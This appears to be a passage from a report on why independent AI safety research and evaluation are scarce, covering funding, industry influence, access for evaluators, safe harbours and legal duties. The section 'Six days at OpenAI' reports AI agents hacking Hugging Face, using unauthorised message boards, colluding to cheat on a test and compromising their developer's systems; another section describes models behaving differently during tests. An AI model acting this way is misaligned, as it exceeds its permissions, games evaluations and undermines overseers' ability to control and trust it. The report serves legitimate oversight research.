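The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million in 2025, or roughly $2 for every $1,000 of private AI investment in the United States. This comparison shows scale but does not measure how much of the AI industry's effort goes to safety. Private investment pays for chips and data centres, which a study of chatbot users mostly does not need. It also pays for the companies' own safety teams, so the investment figure includes some safety spending.

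Company figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's 6% covers a single week and does not measure staff or salaries. Some company spending on safety does not fund research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That money pays for supervising models and may produce no new public knowledge.

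*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in several countries began to pay for the work. Government funding may no longer be ahead, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024.

The same analysis found that a topic's funding rarely matched the research attention it received. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This seems to weaken the idea that funders set the agenda, but grants don't include what companies spend on their own researchers. Interpretability was the second most common topic among the company papers that Delaney's team found, so company money might explain some of this attention.

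### How industry could shape the agenda

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of university computer scientists with the tobacco industry's funding of academics. Such funding gives companies an opportunity to influence which questions academics ask, even if they never tell anyone what to study. Showing that companies have used this opportunity would require comparing the topics that funded researchers choose with those of similar researchers who take no company money.

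Industry can also influence which questions get studied through its control of resources. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry had come to dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that modern AI research depends on. Chesterman and Loy make a similar argument in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and add that universities struggle to reproduce or challenge results from systems they cannot inspect. Companies also hold most of the records of how people use AI products, which could help explain why even universities publish so little about those products in use.

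Company papers were also cited more often in the count by Strauss and colleagues, with an average of 78 citations compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Strauss's team sees this as evidence that a few firms now steer the field. But it is also evidence that these firms have done safety research that others find useful, which doesn't fit the simple view that industry holds back safety research.

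Even philanthropic money is linked to the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major donors, also depend heavily on AI. A donor in this position might hesitate to pay for research that could damage AI companies.

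There is some evidence against that worry. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI. According to Manifund, when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to judge. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the safety-related grants it described in June.

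### Research that companies keep to themselves

As with Bing Chat, outsiders who count company papers cannot tell withheld research from undone science. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold safety research because competitors could use it to improve their own models, or because attackers could learn how to get around a safeguard. Sometimes researchers just don't want to spend the effort to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues add the fear of lawsuits, since detailed records of how people use a product can reveal bias or manipulation.

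The best public sign of withholding is a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published research on generative AI between 2023 and 2024. Strauss's team cites reporting by Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be publishing less on purpose, for competitive reasons. The team also suggests that the fall could reflect DeepMind's change from a pure research laboratory into the home of Gemini, Google's main AI product. The fall covers generative AI as a whole, so it does not show that DeepMind suppressed unwelcome safety findings.

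Withheld and undone research need different remedies. If nobody has studied how a company's chatbot affects lonely teenagers, somebody has to pay for a study. But if the company has already studied this and not published the results, the public needs those results. Funding a new study would waste money if the unpublished one is good, although an independent repeat might still be worth having.

### Time, cost and prestige

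Many of the missing studies are also slow, expensive and unfashionable. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about why so few of them do research with human participants. Respondents rated how much each barrier affected them from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee lost a grant and could not carry out a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

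Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. Some interviewees said existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed, which is a legitimate reason for caution. Others described pressure from colleagues. One theorist avoided studies of people because she feared others would dismiss them as women's work, and a doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks and AGI planned to slip social questions into a thesis that looked technical. But worries about careers scored only 0.9 in the survey, so this pressure may be severe for a few people and minor for most.

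The survey cannot rule out industry influence, because the barriers it reports do not include pressure from companies. Most participants also came through a single conference, which people who had already left the field would not have attended. In the original account of undone science, elites shape research largely by deciding what to fund, so a lack of money is not entirely separate from the power to set agendas.

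Some topics help separate the cost explanation from the commercial one, because the two predict different amounts of research. If cost alone explained the neglect, studies of model organisms would be common, since researchers can do them on a computer without recruiting anyone. They are rare, which fits the commercial explanation, but the topic is also new. If commercial incentives alone explained the neglect, universities would devote a much larger share of their research to persuasive and addictive chatbots than companies do. The difference is only slight, though the available numbers are small.

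For research on products in use, practical difficulty and industry's interests probably reinforce each other. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent needs participants, months of work and often data from a company that has little to gain from the answer. Industry is a weaker explanation for why safety papers almost never discuss race. Many university researchers study discrimination, but the field classes their work as ethics rather than safety.

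## Why is independent evaluation of AI scarce, and what has been tried?

Independent evaluators test an AI system without working for its developer or needing the developer's permission to publish. Few people can thoroughly test the most advanced commercial systems this way, because developers control much of what such testing requires.

| What an evaluator needs | Who usually controls it | What happens without it |
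|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | Tests miss dangerous abilities |
| Records of how people use it | The developer | Outsiders cannot tell how common a harm is |
| Computing power | Cloud companies, and developers that give researchers free credits | Evaluators run fewer and smaller tests |
| Legal protection | Developers, through their terms of service, and lawmakers | Researchers avoid sensitive topics |
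| Money | Governments, philanthropists and companies | Slow studies do not happen |
| Freedom to publish | The developer, if the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement | The company learns the results but the public may not |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators inspect everything inside the model and retrain it. Evaluators also need time, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

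Lack of access can make research undoable, even when there is money for it. Suppose a psychologist wants to know how many of a chatbot's users talk to it for hours every night. The study will stay undone if nobody funds it, but if the company refuses to share its usage records, even a generous grant may not be enough. In the chlorine dispute, there were too many chemicals to test, whereas here a single company could make the study possible by agreeing to share its records.

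### What developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers had published alongside new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored how much detail these gave on seven topics: 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

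This probably exaggerates the difference. The team found outside studies by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The scores also measure only how detailed an evaluation is, and a detailed evaluation can still be bad.

The change in developers' reports over time is more informative. The table below shows the team's average quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models released each quarter.

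| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | January–September 2025 (47 models) | Can outsiders study it without the developer's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | Partly |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 | Only roughly |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 | Only roughly |
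| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 | Hardly |

Different developers released models in the two periods, which may explain some of the change. But Reuel and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Anthropic each reported less over time. Reporting fell most sharply on environmental impact, which outsiders cannot measure well. The impact of running a model depends partly on where it runs, and some companies that rent out computing power will not reveal even the postcode of a data centre.

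Developers reported environmental impacts in 2022, so they could presumably do it again. The team interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, and some explained why reporting had declined. One said of the environment that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell a product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but they are more direct evidence of commercial influence than a count of papers, because the interviewees were involved in the work.

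### Research that arrives too late

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that research cannot keep up with digital products. A University of Cambridge summary of the article describes a cycle in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and data. Good evidence therefore comes late, and governments struggle to regulate without it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety research without causal evidence, "which they also decline to fund".

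The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem for AI policy, which it calls the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments may choose ineffective policies if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The report says that limited access to records of real conversations holds back independent research on how chatbots and AI companions affect people. Most outsiders cannot build a comparable model to study, because developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

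Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". Policymakers would need less evidence to start testing a possible remedy, such as a change to a product's design, while research on the harm continued. The threshold would be even lower for a company that obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, which most of the other proposals do not. Weak evidence would sometimes lead researchers to test useless remedies, but a failed trial usually does less harm than a mistaken ban.

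They also want public registries where people can report harms. A registry does not need companies' permission and could reveal a new problem quickly. But it would not show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report and only the company knows how many others used the product without trouble.

### Permission to look for faults

Researchers can also lose their accounts for testing public AI systems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms of service banned much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's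 work.

Longpre's team also describes researchers who chose milder topics because they feared the consequences, much like the scientists in the forbidden-knowledge interviews. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred from doing it at all.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, which usually means keeping a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Before the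 proposal was published, OpenAI read a draft and in response extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise for AI companies to adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from its terms of service and agrees not to take legal action over it. The statement names no independent judge of good faith, and it defines good-faith research as work that mainly protects the AI system or its users. A researcher who studies harm to other people, such as the victims of fake sexual images, may therefore be less sure of protection.

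According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, American law gives researchers no clear safe harbour for testing AI systems, although some common testing techniques may not break the copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

Safe harbours remove a deterrent with little burden on companies. But they provide no usage records, computing power or money, and do not help with questions that researchers cannot answer by prompting a model.

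### Evaluators who depend on an invitation

Some organisations get deeper access by agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives as examples the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the nonprofits Apollo Research and METR. It also notes that outside access in general still depends on the developer's discretion.

Government institutes are publicly funded and do not have to sell their services to the companies they test. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic gave models to government researchers, who discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities. But an institute without a legal right to access companies' models has to stay on good terms with them, which may make it cautious about what it publishes.

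METR faces the same difficulty and has no government backing. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It also evaluates some models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement.

A developer that invites an outside evaluation can restrict what the evaluator publishes. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR judged the model to be low-risk, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed that conclusion, but an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish is not fully independent.

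### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, though no law required it to. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote that OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their raw reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits to analyse the material with AI. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this could weaken the investigation.

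OpenAI also limited the period and the questions that the investigation covered. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked only about events between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded both of these activities, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not query the internal model behind most of the activity to test what would have made the agents behave differently.

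The result was METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It opens with a statement, reposted by the blog beSpacific, that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers learned that about 1,200 agents had helped each other cheat on a test and that 700 had joined the attack, which nobody could have worked out from public information.

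The invitation made possible some research that could not otherwise have been done, but it left out the questions that matter most for judging OpenAI, such as whether its safeguards were adequate. Greenblatt called the company's cooperation "an excellent precedent", and it was much better than an internal report alone. METR wants to make the practice routine. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log cases of misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation. That would be a larger improvement if the researchers also chose the questions.

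### When the official test misses the harm

Official standards can help outsiders' findings be taken seriously, as the approved laboratory method did for the bucket samples in Louisiana. A company will find it harder to dismiss a result if the evaluator followed recognised rules for recording the model's version, the prompts and the settings. Charnock and colleagues add that agreed standards would save time in negotiating access. They cite AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess what they are testing.

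But a standard that defines safety as a score can give a company a reason to ignore harm that the score does not measure. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company could point to scores like these when users complain of bad advice, much as Louisiana officials pointed to the legal average.

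Official tests also lose value once developers aim for them. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's performance during them. An AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without being instructed to. Gasser et al. recommend using several evaluators with different incentives and letting benchmarks expire unless someone shows that they still work.

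Outsiders would probably benefit most from standards for gathering evidence about products in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release lacks established methods and even common terminology. Without agreed methods, a company can dismiss almost any study of its users as unreliable.

### Reasons to limit access

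Companies have good reasons not to give everyone full access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters could learn how to defeat them, and a leak would help attackers. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, such as a model's size, which outsiders can work out from its word probabilities. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and those who work with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Sharing usage records also raises privacy concerns, since people tell chatbots things they would not want a researcher to read.

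Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of everything an auditor opens, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not take them away. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. For personal data, Longpre and colleagues cite the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for access to Meta's social media data.

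Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, partly because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. That is weak support, since a company can accept only the assessments it finds comfortable. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that some tools for protecting secrets are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. The case for strict limits on white-box access is therefore strong.

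The case for secrecy is much weaker for many of the gaps that Reuel's team found. A company can publish its energy use or its content moderators' pay without giving outsiders access to the model. These figures might interest competitors, but they would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Making access a legal duty

Laws could give evaluators access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to provide "appropriate" access, information and time, but it does not specify what this means in practice. Charnock interprets the code's least demanding standard as black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update but not a model with major new abilities.

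Members of the US Congress proposed bills in late 2026 that would set up evaluations or place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators with a right to be inside a company could ask the questions that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. University researchers would gain much less unless the government published the findings or shared the data. Evaluators chosen by a government would also share its priorities, so research that an administration dislikes could stay undone.

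SB 813, a Californian bill, proposed a voluntary certification scheme. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), independent organisations would certify that a company meets a heightened standard of care on a risk such as children's safety, and the company would get some protection from liability in return. The bill stalled in 2025, and its supporters planned to bring back a revised version. The liability protection would give companies a reason to accept outside evaluation, but it would also make the quality of the test very important. If a certified chatbot harmed a child in a way the test had missed, the family might find it harder to sue, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to force a company to hand over its records.
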